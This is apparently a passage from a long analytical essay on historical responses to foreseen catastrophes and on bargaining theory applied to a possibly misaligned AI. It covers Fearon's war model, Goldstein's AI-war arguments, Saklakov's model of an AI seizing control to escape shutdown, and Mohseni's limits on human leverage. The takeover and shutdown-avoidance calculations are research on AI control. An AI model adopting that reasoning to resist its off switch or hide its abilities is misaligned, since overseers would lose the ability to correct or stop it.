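| Climate change | Yes | Partly | Partly, 2015 | Far too little |

The first column is all "yes" because the table includes only catastrophes that someone foresaw. The later columns show that in most of the failures, people at least partly believed the warning but could not agree on a remedy or did not carry it out.

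### What the successes have in common

People often attribute the success on ozone to the small number of companies that made CFCs, which is probably only part of the explanation. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so regulators knew whom to talk to. But only one country had atomic bombs in 1946, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Countless organisations had the year-2000 fault, and they fixed it because doing so protected their own payroll and billing. Having few producers seems to help most when each would otherwise gain by leaving the effort to others. Climate change combines that temptation with a vast number of producers and users. Experimenters have reproduced the temptation in small groups.

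The availability of cheap substitutes fits the record better. Chemical companies found replacements for CFCs, and smallpox vaccine cost little per dose. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute for most of the time scientists were warning about them. Now that solar and wind power are cheaper, emissions are growing more slowly. Carbon Brief puts average growth at 1.7 percent a year for 1990–2015 and 0.8 percent since 2016, and according to UNEP's summary, solar and wind have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. A country that wants a nuclear weapon for its security has no obvious substitute, unless an ally offers protection.

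All four successes also involved a danger that people could measure. Doctors could count smallpox cases, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Preparedness for a pandemic is much harder to measure. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second, and both later had high death rates from Covid-19. The climate case shows that measurement isn't enough, since few hazards have been measured more.

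People responding to these threats have also had time to correct errors. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer, and governments strengthened it as the evidence came in. Some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. The smallpox campaign also changed its method partway through. Climate negotiators have had decades to correct their errors but have used much of that time to delay. The Mail & Guardian reports that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

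There are too few cases to tell which of these features matters most, and several of them often appear together. The record does suggest that people handle a foreseen danger well when acting requires little sacrifice and a first attempt can safely fail. If activating a misaligned superintelligence is irreversible, as one school of thought holds, a first attempt could not safely fail. How much of a sacrifice it would be to stop before that point depends on how much governments and companies expect to gain from building it.

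### Passive hazards and adversaries

Passive hazards such as asteroids and ozone-depleting chlorine don't adapt to the spacecraft or treaties used against them, so a defence that works once will probably work again. An adversary, however, studies the defence and changes its behaviour to get past it. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, for example, the Soviet military moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and kept blaming the outbreak on contaminated meat. Viruses are somewhere in between, because they can't plan but natural selection favours variants that escape immunity, as happened repeatedly with Covid-19.

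People can also act as adversaries when the hazard itself is passive. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities cracked down. Air sampling can reveal illegal production even when the factories are hidden from inspectors. This safeguard may be weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

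The nuclear and biological cases had adversaries from the start, and on the whole they went worse. The Baruch Plan failed because neither side would go first and trust the other to follow. For almost two decades, the Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better, but most of its members had no strong wish for a bomb, and it was less effective with governments that did. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme as a member until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty. South Africa is an encouraging exception. It built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, but it did so as its conflicts with its neighbours were ending, and nobody had outmanoeuvred it.

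Eliminating a passive hazard can create an opportunity for an adversary. Once smallpox was gone, countries stopped vaccinating against it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox virus by the ton as a weapon. If he was right, the Soviet Union, which had proposed eradicating smallpox, also planned to exploit the resulting loss of immunity.

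Before anyone builds a superintelligence, the likely adversaries are governments and companies that might evade a ban, so the arms treaties are a better guide than the asteroid test. The many public warnings about AI in 2026 complete only the first of the four steps. Once a misaligned AI is running and can respond to what people do, the closest of these cases is the Soviet biological programme. The people who ran it deceived foreign governments for years, though they were no more intelligent than the people they deceived.

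### Near misses and the bias of survival

Every case here comes from a civilisation that survived. If one of these dangers had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it, so history contains no such failure whether the risk was large or small. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence that the risks it faced were low. If humanity has been through ten crises, each with a probability *p* of ending it, the probability of surviving all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This is about 90 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and about 35 percent if *p* is 10 percent. Even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, it therefore favours the lower risk by less than three to one. Some philosophers argue that it doesn't count at all, because anyone who is around to ask must have survived in either case.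 Others answer with John Leslie's example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose.

The bias is weaker for disasters that leave survivors. A pandemic or a hotter climate leaves many people alive to record it, and most nuclear wars probably would too. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore some evidence that the risk in any one year is not very high. The record is also biased in the other direction, because people forget disasters they prevented or decide afterwards that the danger was never real, as many did with the year-2000 computer bug.

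Near misses help with both problems, because survivors can count them. One occurred just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the Americans were very tense. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at an early-warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that a first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system and that ground radar showed nothing. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

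It isn't clear how close this came to war. Petrov's superiors might have had the same doubts about an attack with only five missiles, and Soviet commanders would probably have waited for radar to confirm it. But Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the odds of the alarm being real were about even, and another officer might have reported an attack. The Soviet Union had foreseen a nuclear strike and built an elaborate system to detect one, and a false alarm from that system created the danger. The incident became public only in the 1990s, so any count of similar incidents based on what governments have disclosed is probably too low.

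## When two sides can strike a deal instead of fighting

Humans wouldn't need to defeat a misaligned AI if they could make a deal with it. A deal only requires that both sides prefer it to fighting, and fighting harms even the winner. The political scientist James Fearon built the standard model of war on this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states with sensible leaders ever fight, when they could agree in advance on roughly what the war would decide and avoid the losses.

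### Why a better deal than war exists

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p*, and B takes everything with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. These two values are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails.

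A prefers a deal to war if A's share is above *p* − *a*. B prefers the deal if A's share is below *p* + *b*. The bargaining range is every share between those limits, all of which are better for both sides than fighting. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting costs something.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. If they agree that A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25, both do better than they would by fighting. The same is true of any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9.

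The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides have to recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither can enjoy gambling for its own sake. They also have to be able to divide the prize, which is difficult if they are fighting over a throne. Fearon thinks an indivisible prize is rarely the real obstacle, because the sides can add money, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, agrees that even when the prize can't be divided, some deals are better than war, and argues that the difficulty is getting the sides to keep to them.

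### A deal that leaves the weak side almost nothing

Now suppose A would win with probability 0.99, and the damage from fighting would be only 0.001 for A but 0.05 for B. War is worth 0.989 to A, so A will refuse any smaller share, which leaves at most 0.011 for B. For B, war is worth 0.01 − 0.05, or −0.04, so B would rather surrender everything than fight. A deal is still possible, but B's share would be between nothing and about 1 percent.

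B's share within that range depends on who sets the terms. In one version of Fearon's model, one side makes a demand and the other can only accept it or fight. If both know each other's strength, the side making the demand takes all the gains from avoiding war. An AI that negotiated better than people would probably push their share towards the bottom of the range.

A 1 percent share could still be generous if the prize were large enough. One percent of the solar system's resources, for instance, might support everyone alive in comfort. But the model doesn't guarantee the weak side even that much, so the possibility of a deal doesn't show that the deal would protect people.

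The weak side gains most here by raising the strong side's cost of fighting. If war cost A 0.2 and nothing else changed, A would settle for 0.79, and B could get as much as 0.21 despite having almost no chance of winning. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so the same physical damage counts for less to a side that cares more about winning. A threat to destroy a data centre might deter an AI with modest aims but hardly matter to one that wanted everything.

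### Private information

If a deal better than fighting always exists, the two sides fight only when something stops them from finding it or keeping it. One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them.

Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Each can refuse to bargain and pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both have an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both. But if each is certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much.

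The players could in principle share what they know and correct their estimates, but their claims often aren't credible, because a weak player also gains by claiming to be strong. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan would have compromised, and Russia might have too if it had known how good the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, the plan would have been less likely to work.

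A side can make its claims more believable by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, but this can be dangerous. In July 1914 German leaders discounted Russian warnings because they expected Russia to bluster whatever its intentions. The military preparations that might have convinced them also made it harder for everyone to back down.

The side making an offer faces a related trade-off even if nobody lies. A larger concession is more likely to satisfy the opponent but leaves that side with less. Powell explains that the best offer under uncertainty usually carries some risk of refusal, so a sensible negotiator may knowingly accept some chance of war.

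### The commitment problem

Two sides can agree completely about each other's strength and still fail to reach a deal, because both see that one of them will have a reason to break it later. This is the commitment problem, and it is most serious when one side is becoming stronger.

Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of three periods. Humans have a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but this drops to 0.05 from the second period onwards. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period, including the one in which they fight. Fighting now is therefore worth 3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 to humans.

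If the humans keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. After that, a war over the last two periods would be worth 2 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0 to them. They would accept getting nothing rather than fight, so the AI has no reason to give them anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to them, compared with 1.4 for war. Even if the humans could dictate the later terms, the AI would insist on the 1.8 it could expect from fighting over the last two periods, which would leave the humans 0.2 and make peace worth only 1.2.

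Yet splitting the prize equally in every period would give each side 1.5, which is better than war for both. The AI would gladly promise this at the start. Once it was stronger, though, it would get 1 over the last two periods by keeping the promise and at least 1.8 by breaking it. Humans can foresee this, so they attack while they still have an even chance. This can happen without either side lying or misjudging anything. Humans also don't need to expect the AI ever to attack them, since, as Fearon points out, a declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

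The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the humans' chance of winning fell to 0.3 in the second period and reached 0.05 only in the third, fighting in the second period would still be worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to them. The AI would have to concede that much, so peace could be worth up to 1.5 to the humans, and they would have no reason to attack at the start.

Fearon's own version has no final period. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight each side gives the next period relative to the present one, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift. The declining side, whose cost of war is *b*, attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)². When both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, δ is close to 1 and *b*(1 − δ)² is close to 0. Even a fairly small sudden shift can then cause war, because one period of generous concessions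 can't make up for a permanently worse position.

A large advantage from striking first makes a deal harder in a similar way. If each side would win with probability 0.7 by attacking first, and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, each needs a share of at least 0.6 to hold back. Those shares add up to 1.2, more than the whole prize. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate. He doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war on its own, since European leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, but the advantage does leave less room for a deal.

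Sometimes making a concession changes the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Powell argues that the same mechanism operates in all these cases, because each involves a large, rapid shift in power.

He also thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. As Britain learned more about Hitler in 1939, it became more certain that it would rather fight him than satisfy his demands. People who studied an AI closely might likewise conclude that no deal with it would last, in which case better information would make conflict more likely. Powell adds that a state may have reason to fight even when it can deter a threat, because paying for deterrence indefinitely may cost more than trying to remove the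 threat.

Neither obstacle makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but don't explain which disputes end in one, so explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon's model is more useful for identifying what makes a situation dangerous than for predicting a war.

### Goldstein's application to AI

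In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both obstacles would be unusually severe between humans and AI. He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can anticipate what others will do, and that have roughly human-level power. These systems might act as one agent, as a large group of copies, or under something like a government. He expects that a conflict could resemble a war between states or a civil war, with AI systems working inside human states.

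His first argument for expecting private information is that an AI's strength is hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely the AI is to win a war. Nobody has fought a war against an AI, biological weapons would be useless against software, and researchers have limited insight into how AI systems reach their decisions. A system may also behave differently outside the conditions in which people tested it.

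Goldstein recognises that two sides can agree on their chances even when the outcome is hard to predict. He therefore adds that humans and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that people who see AI as a mere tool may be far too confident of winning. Bluffing could also work better than usual when so much is uncertain. These are plausible reasons to expect disagreement, though an AI good at predicting people might judge its own chances very accurately. Even then, it would have to convince humans that its estimate was right.

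His case for the commitment problem seems stronger, because developers build AI to improve rapidly. More computing power and data have brought fairly predictable gains, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly help to improve their successors. Each of these would make it harder for an AI to promise moderation later. Some of the most obvious things to negotiate would also shift power themselves, such as whether an AI may improve itself or whether humans keep a working off switch. Whichever side concedes on the off switch becomes weaker in later negotiations.

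Goldstein also worries about how a war would escalate. Human enemies often limit a war by observing boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline, the line between soldiers and civilians or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called obvious boundaries like these "focal points". They work best when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in exchange for their own, and its data centres may be inside human cities, so even two sides that wanted a limited war might not know where to stop.

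The remedies follow from the diagnosis:

- To reduce disagreement about strength, he proposes better tests of military ability, research into how AI systems work, and war games.
- Against sudden power shifts, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems.
- To create boundaries that both sides recognise, he suggests giving AI a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of computers.
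- To make peace more valuable, he recommends trade, with property and contract rights for AI, and a place for AI in democratic institutions.

Territory, property and votes would give an AI more to lose in a war, but they could also make it more powerful, which conflicts with the proposal to limit its growth. The limit on growth fits the model better. In the three-period example, a limit that kept the humans' chance of winning at 0.25 or higher would let the AI offer them a peace worth at least as much as war.

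Goldstein restricts his argument to AI of broadly human power. He says that strategic models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. A deal is still mathematically possible in the example with a winning probability of 0.99, but the weaker side's share and its reason for hope both shrink towards zero as the gap grows. His remedies are therefore aimed at the stage when an AI could threaten humans but would still lose a lot by fighting them. They offer little help against a superintelligence that had already passed that stage, particularly if it no longer needed people.

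### A formal model of confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a starker conclusion. In its model, an AI earns one unit of reward in every time step while it runs. In each step, humans shut it down with probability *p*, and after a shutdown it earns nothing. The AI can instead seize control immediately, which means giving up that step's reward and losing a further *C* units, and then run forever with no risk of shutdown. It values each step's reward at γ times that of the step before, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient.

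Staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)) to the AI, and seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. If γ is 0.99 and *p*, the risk of shutdown per step, is 1 percent, staying is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*. The AI gains by seizing control if its losses from doing so, *C*, are less than 48.75 steps of reward. For a less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, the limit on *C* is about 3.74. If γ is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent, the AI won't seize control even if *C* is zero, because it cares too little about later rewards to give up the present one.

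Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first. He concludes that stable peace is impossible if the AI would gain or break even by seizing control, since humans who know this will try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose by seizing control, peace can last. His claim is too strong at the break-even point, where trust and cooperation are still an equilibrium by the usual definition because neither side would gain by abandoning them. His theorem that an aligned AI never seizes control adds little, because he represents alignment as a penalty so large that the AI could never gain by seizing control.

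Two other assumptions in the model matter more: a takeover always succeeds, and the AI must act now or never. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient AI in the first example would need about a 51 percent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. Saklakov also acknowledges that an AI that expects to become more capable might do better to wait. People could mistake that delay for lasting peace.

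The humans' behaviour is just as rigid. The risk of shutdown is fixed, and neither side can make an offer. One obvious offer would be a promise to use the off switch less often. If the risk fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, the largest loss the patient AI would accept to gain control would fall from 48.75 to about 8. Humans would give up some protection, and they would need to make the promise credible. The model gives good reason to worry about a patient AI that could seize control reliably and with little loss to itself. It doesn't show that conflict is inevitable, because it leaves out the bargaining that Fearon's model was designed to study.

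### What can make a deal hold

As Goldstein emphasises, most conflicts between strategic opponents end without violence. States, for example, settle most of their disputes without going to war. This record is evidence that people hold back from fighting because of the harm it would do them, even when they deeply distrust each other. It is less reassuring about AI, because states seldom double their strength within months, and even a small state can usually inflict serious losses on an invader.

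If Goldstein is right that a conflict with AI might resemble a civil war, a deal may be harder to reach, because civil wars have tended to last longer than wars between states. Powell cites figures showing that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years, the two sides usually know a good deal about each other, so private information is a poor explanation for why they keep fighting.

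Verification can help with both obstacles. If inspectors can examine an AI's abilities and count the computers available to it, humans have a reason to believe what they hear about its strength. Inspectors can also detect a broken promise early enough for humans to respond. Inspection works less well if the AI can hide its abilities during a test, and inspection alone doesn't punish a broken promise.

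An outside enforcer can hold both sides to a deal. Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if there were an effective sheriff, and in the three-period example, a guarantor able to hold the AI to an equal split would leave both sides better off than war. As long as governments are more powerful than AI systems, courts and police could enforce agreements between an AI and the people who deal with it. If an AI were more powerful than every human institution, its agreements would need a different guarantor, perhaps other AI systems. Humans would then have to trust those systems not to side with the AI and share the gains.

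A rising side can also make its promises believable by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon notes that this may be in its interest if it prevents an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals matching gains. An AI that expected humans to strike first might agree to leave its power supply and chip production in human hands. The deal would last only if humans kept that control once the AI was strong enough to want it, and the AI could not take it by force, hacking or persuasion.

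## Bargaining with a party that needs nothing from humans

In the bargaining model of war, a weak side gets a share of the prize because the strong side would lose something by fighting it. David Hume considered a case in which the strong side would lose nothing. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak in body and mind to resist them, or even to make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thought common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all, and the creatures would own nothing that people had to respect, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

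Hume's reason was that rules of justice exist because they are useful. Property and promises let people who can hurt or help one another live together, but people with complete power over another species would gain nothing by binding themselves to such rules. *Hume on Resentment* observes that the creatures in his example are rational enough to obey orders, hand over what they have and resent their position. They could presumably understand a contract too, but they wouldn't get one because they have no leverage. This is a problem for the view that language and reasoning alone would spare humans the fate of apes.

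Thomas Hobbes argued a century earlier, in *Leviathan* (1651), that people are never this unequal, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Since nobody is safe, everyone has a reason to seek peace and to give up some freedom if others do the same. Hobbes also thought promises bind people only through fear of what will happen if they break them. If he is right, an agreement with a superintelligence would depend on whether humans could still threaten the superintelligence through plots and alliances.

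Hume thought people already have this kind of power over animals. He added that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over American Indians to imagine themselves in the same position, had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". American Indians did not receive the gentle treatment he expected, even though they could resist. In his next, more hopeful example, men acting together are strong enough to deny women property, but women commonly break up the men's alliance and win a share of society's rights. He attributed this to women's charm. That explanation is outdated, but a weak group may do better when the stronger one is divided.

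### Whether people would trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often say "we don't trade with ants." Grace (2023) thinks they underestimate how useful ants could be. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue to a crack that nobody can reach. People can't get most of these services by force, which would only let them kill the ants and take their crumbs.

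She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and guesses that $5 worth would tempt the ants away from foraging. She calculates that meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass, remove about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so a colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

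On her account, people can't trade with ants because they have no way to tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep an agreement. An AI, however, could talk to people. It wouldn't matter much if people failed to grasp most of its ideas, since even a deal as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful with ants.

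The prices are guesses, but the point about communication doesn't depend on them. The last deal is a problem, though, because ants that leave a kitchen to avoid poison are better off than dead but worse off than if nobody had built the house. A plate of honey in the garden might leave them better off, but a householder who didn't care about ants would offer it only if it was less trouble than poison.

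Grace also concedes that humans may in time be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an AI might eventually do everything people do. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful in a range of niches for a while. How long they do depends on economics rather than on their ability to communicate with AI.

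### Comparative advantage and its limit

A party can have something to sell even when its trading partner is better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or make 20 repairs in a day, while a human crew can write 4 programs or make 8 repairs. The AI gives up 5 programs for every repair it makes, while the crew gives up only half a program.

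If both divide their day equally between the two jobs, the AI ends up with 50 programs and 10 repairs, and the crew with 2 programs and 4 repairs. If the crew instead makes only repairs and trades four of its eight to the AI for 10 programs, the AI needs to make only six repairs itself, which leaves it time to write 70 programs. After giving the crew its 10 programs, the AI has 60 programs and 10 repairs. The crew has 10 programs and 4 repairs, so both are better off.

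The example assumes that the crew exists and keeps the resources it lives on. Suppose the AI could take the crew's land and electricity without any loss to itself and use them to run more copies of itself. If this raised its capacity by 30 percent, it could make its 10 repairs and write 80 programs without the crew. The crew would need at least half a program per repair to be no worse off than without trade, and even at that rate the AI would have only 68 programs. The AI therefore does better by taking than by trading whenever taking would add more than 18 percent to its capacity. The theory of comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it compares trade only with each side working alone.

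It doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Horses could still pull carts after people had lorries, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. Similarly, an AI that could cheaply run another copy of itself would never pay a person more for a job than the copy would cost.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that the size of the solar system would not give a superintelligence a reason to leave Earth alone. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. He also wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit that he could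 buy more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade for their sunlight only by using it to make something that the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light.

This refutes the claim that the solar system's size alone would protect people. An AI might still have some reason to spare them, and even a very slight one would be enough when sparing them means giving up only one part in 2.2 billion.

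### Deals that leave humans worse off than before AI

People often hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other, so that both continue to benefit from the relationship, as in what biologists call a mutualism. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that people who hope for this confuse two benchmarks. They want to be better off than they were before AI, but bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. That can be much lower if the AI can hurt them or take what they have. Like the ants in the kitchen, they could accept a peaceful deal because it was better than the alternative and still wish that the other party had never appeared.

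Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, which is worth 1 − *e*^(−*sx*) to them, where *s* measures how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans have the whole unit and *s* is 1, so the baseline is 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, which lets humans live as well as before on less. They reach the baseline when *sx* equals 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*.

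The AI gets the rest of the resources, and each unit yields κ (kappa) units of whatever it is trying to produce. It produces this much only if humans receive the small share that keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going, and otherwise it produces a fraction θ (theta) of that output. θ ranges from 0, if the AI depends on humans completely, to 1, if it doesn't need them at all.

An AI that cares nothing about people will never give up more than 1 − θ of the resources in exchange for human cooperation, because that cooperation is worth at most that share of its output. A trade can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if 1 − θ is larger than both 1/*s*, the share that humans need, and the share that keeps human labour and institutions going. Capability doesn't appear in this condition, because κ multiplies the AI's output both with and without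 human help. An extremely capable AI that needed people could therefore still give them a large share, even if a much weaker AI had no reason to give them anything because it didn't need them.

Even an AI that needs people completely may not leave them better off than before. Suppose *s* is 10, the share needed to keep human labour going is 0.05, and people would lose half their old living standard if talks failed. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only the 0.05, which is worth about 0.39 to them. That is more than the 0.32 they would have without a deal but well below their original 0.63. Mohseni traces one path along which the AI becomes both more independent and a stronger bargainer. On that path, trade stops protecting people when θ is only about 0.34, although deals that would benefit both sides remain possible until θ reaches 0.67.

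Humans also have leverage if they can hurt the AI. Mohseni uses γ (gamma) for the fraction of its maximum output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed. An AI that does not care about people will leave them at or above their old standard only if 1 − θ + γ exceeds 1/*s*. For Hume's creatures, θ is 1 and γ is 0, so nothing compels their masters to leave them anything.

### Putting numbers on human leverage

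This example uses Mohseni's conditions but is not his. Let *s* be 10, so that humans need a share of 0.1, and suppose that maintaining human labour and institutions takes no more than that. Exchange alone can protect people only while θ is below 0.9. If θ is 0.95, trade can justify a share of at most 0.05, so γ must exceed 0.05. If the AI is fully independent, γ must exceed 0.1, meaning that people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

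Now suppose humans can inflict a loss of at most 0.3 units of output, however capable the AI is. At a capability of 1, γ is 0.3, which is more than enough to protect them. The threat stops working once capability reaches 3, and at a capability of 10 the same loss is only 3 percent of the AI's output.

The result changes if AI makes human resources more productive as fast as it becomes more capable. For example, if *s* is always ten times κ, the share that people need shrinks at the same rate as γ, and the fixed threat keeps working however capable the AI becomes.

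| Capability (κ) | γ from a fixed loss of 0.3 | Share needed if *s* stays at 10 | Share needed if *s* is 10 × κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If *s* rises more slowly than capability, a fixed threat eventually fails. For example, if *s* grows as the square root of κ, the threat fails at a capability of 9. Much therefore depends on whether AI lowers the cost of a good human life as quickly as it outgrows the damage that people can do to it, and nobody can yet compare those rates.

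Mohseni points out that peace based on γ alone is also not mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist. It would always have a reason to look for a way to disarm them.

Once people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni represents this care as the weight α, between 0 and 1, that the AI puts on human welfare, with the rest on its own goal. If the AI doesn't need humans and has all the bargaining power, it leaves them above the old baseline only if α is greater than κ/(κ + *s*/*e*). With *s* at 10, the required weight is 0.21 when capability κ is 1, 0.73 when it is 10 and 0.96 when it is 100. If *s* grows in step with κ, the required weight stays at 0.21. The exact figures mean little, because they depend on the units used for the two payoffs. Mohseni concludes from the rise towards 1 that trade can't replace alignment.

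### Legal rights and shared law

Goldstein's proposal to give AI property and contract rights also appears in his work with the legal scholar Peter Salib. They start from a game in which humans and an AI each decide whether to attack. In their illustrative figures, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

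Legal rights would let humans and AIs trade year after year, and an attacker would lose all future trade. Suppose trade with humans earns an AI 10 units a year more than it could make alone, and it values each year's gain at nine-tenths of the previous year's. Continued trade is then worth 100 to it, so it would lose more than it gained by ending trade to seize property worth 60. But if people become less useful and trade brings in only 2 a year, continued trade is worth 20, and the AI gains more by seizing the property. Like Goldstein's other remedies, the proposal does not cover the most capable systems, which he and Salib say "may simply not need anything from humans". It seems sound for AI that would still lose something if trade ended.

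The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law more generally. According to Mohseni, Hanson thinks it matters more that humans and AI accept the same law than that they share values. People could then live on income from what they own, much as pensioners do. Unlike wages, this income wouldn't require them to do useful work. AI systems might also want their property to be secure from one another, and might hesitate to confiscate human property if that made everyone else's look less safe.

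Human societies have often protected property for some people while excluding others. Hume mentions that many nations in his day made women "incapable of all property", and this did not make men's estates less secure. An AI legal system could protect AIs' property and exclude humans just as easily, unless people had some way to make that harmful to the AIs. Mohseni's own answer requires an enforcer once AI is stronger than human institutions. People would depend on whether an AI enforcer cared about them, and a constraint inside the AI itself would be a form of alignment.

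### Competition among AIs

Several AIs might bid against one another for human help. In Mohseni's model, this pushes the human share up to 1 − θ, the full value of human cooperation. If θ is 0.5, people could get up to half of the resources. If θ is 0.95, they get at most 0.05, however many AIs are bidding, but they would need 0.1 if *s* is 10. The AIs might also be copies of one model that negotiate as a single party instead of competing.

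He makes a similar reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues from comparative advantage that well-paid human jobs could survive because the supply of AI is limited. If humans add anything at all to production, θ is below 1, but they need to add more than the share it takes to support them. Smith allows an exception if the energy used to support people could run more computers instead, in which case it might be profitable to let them starve.

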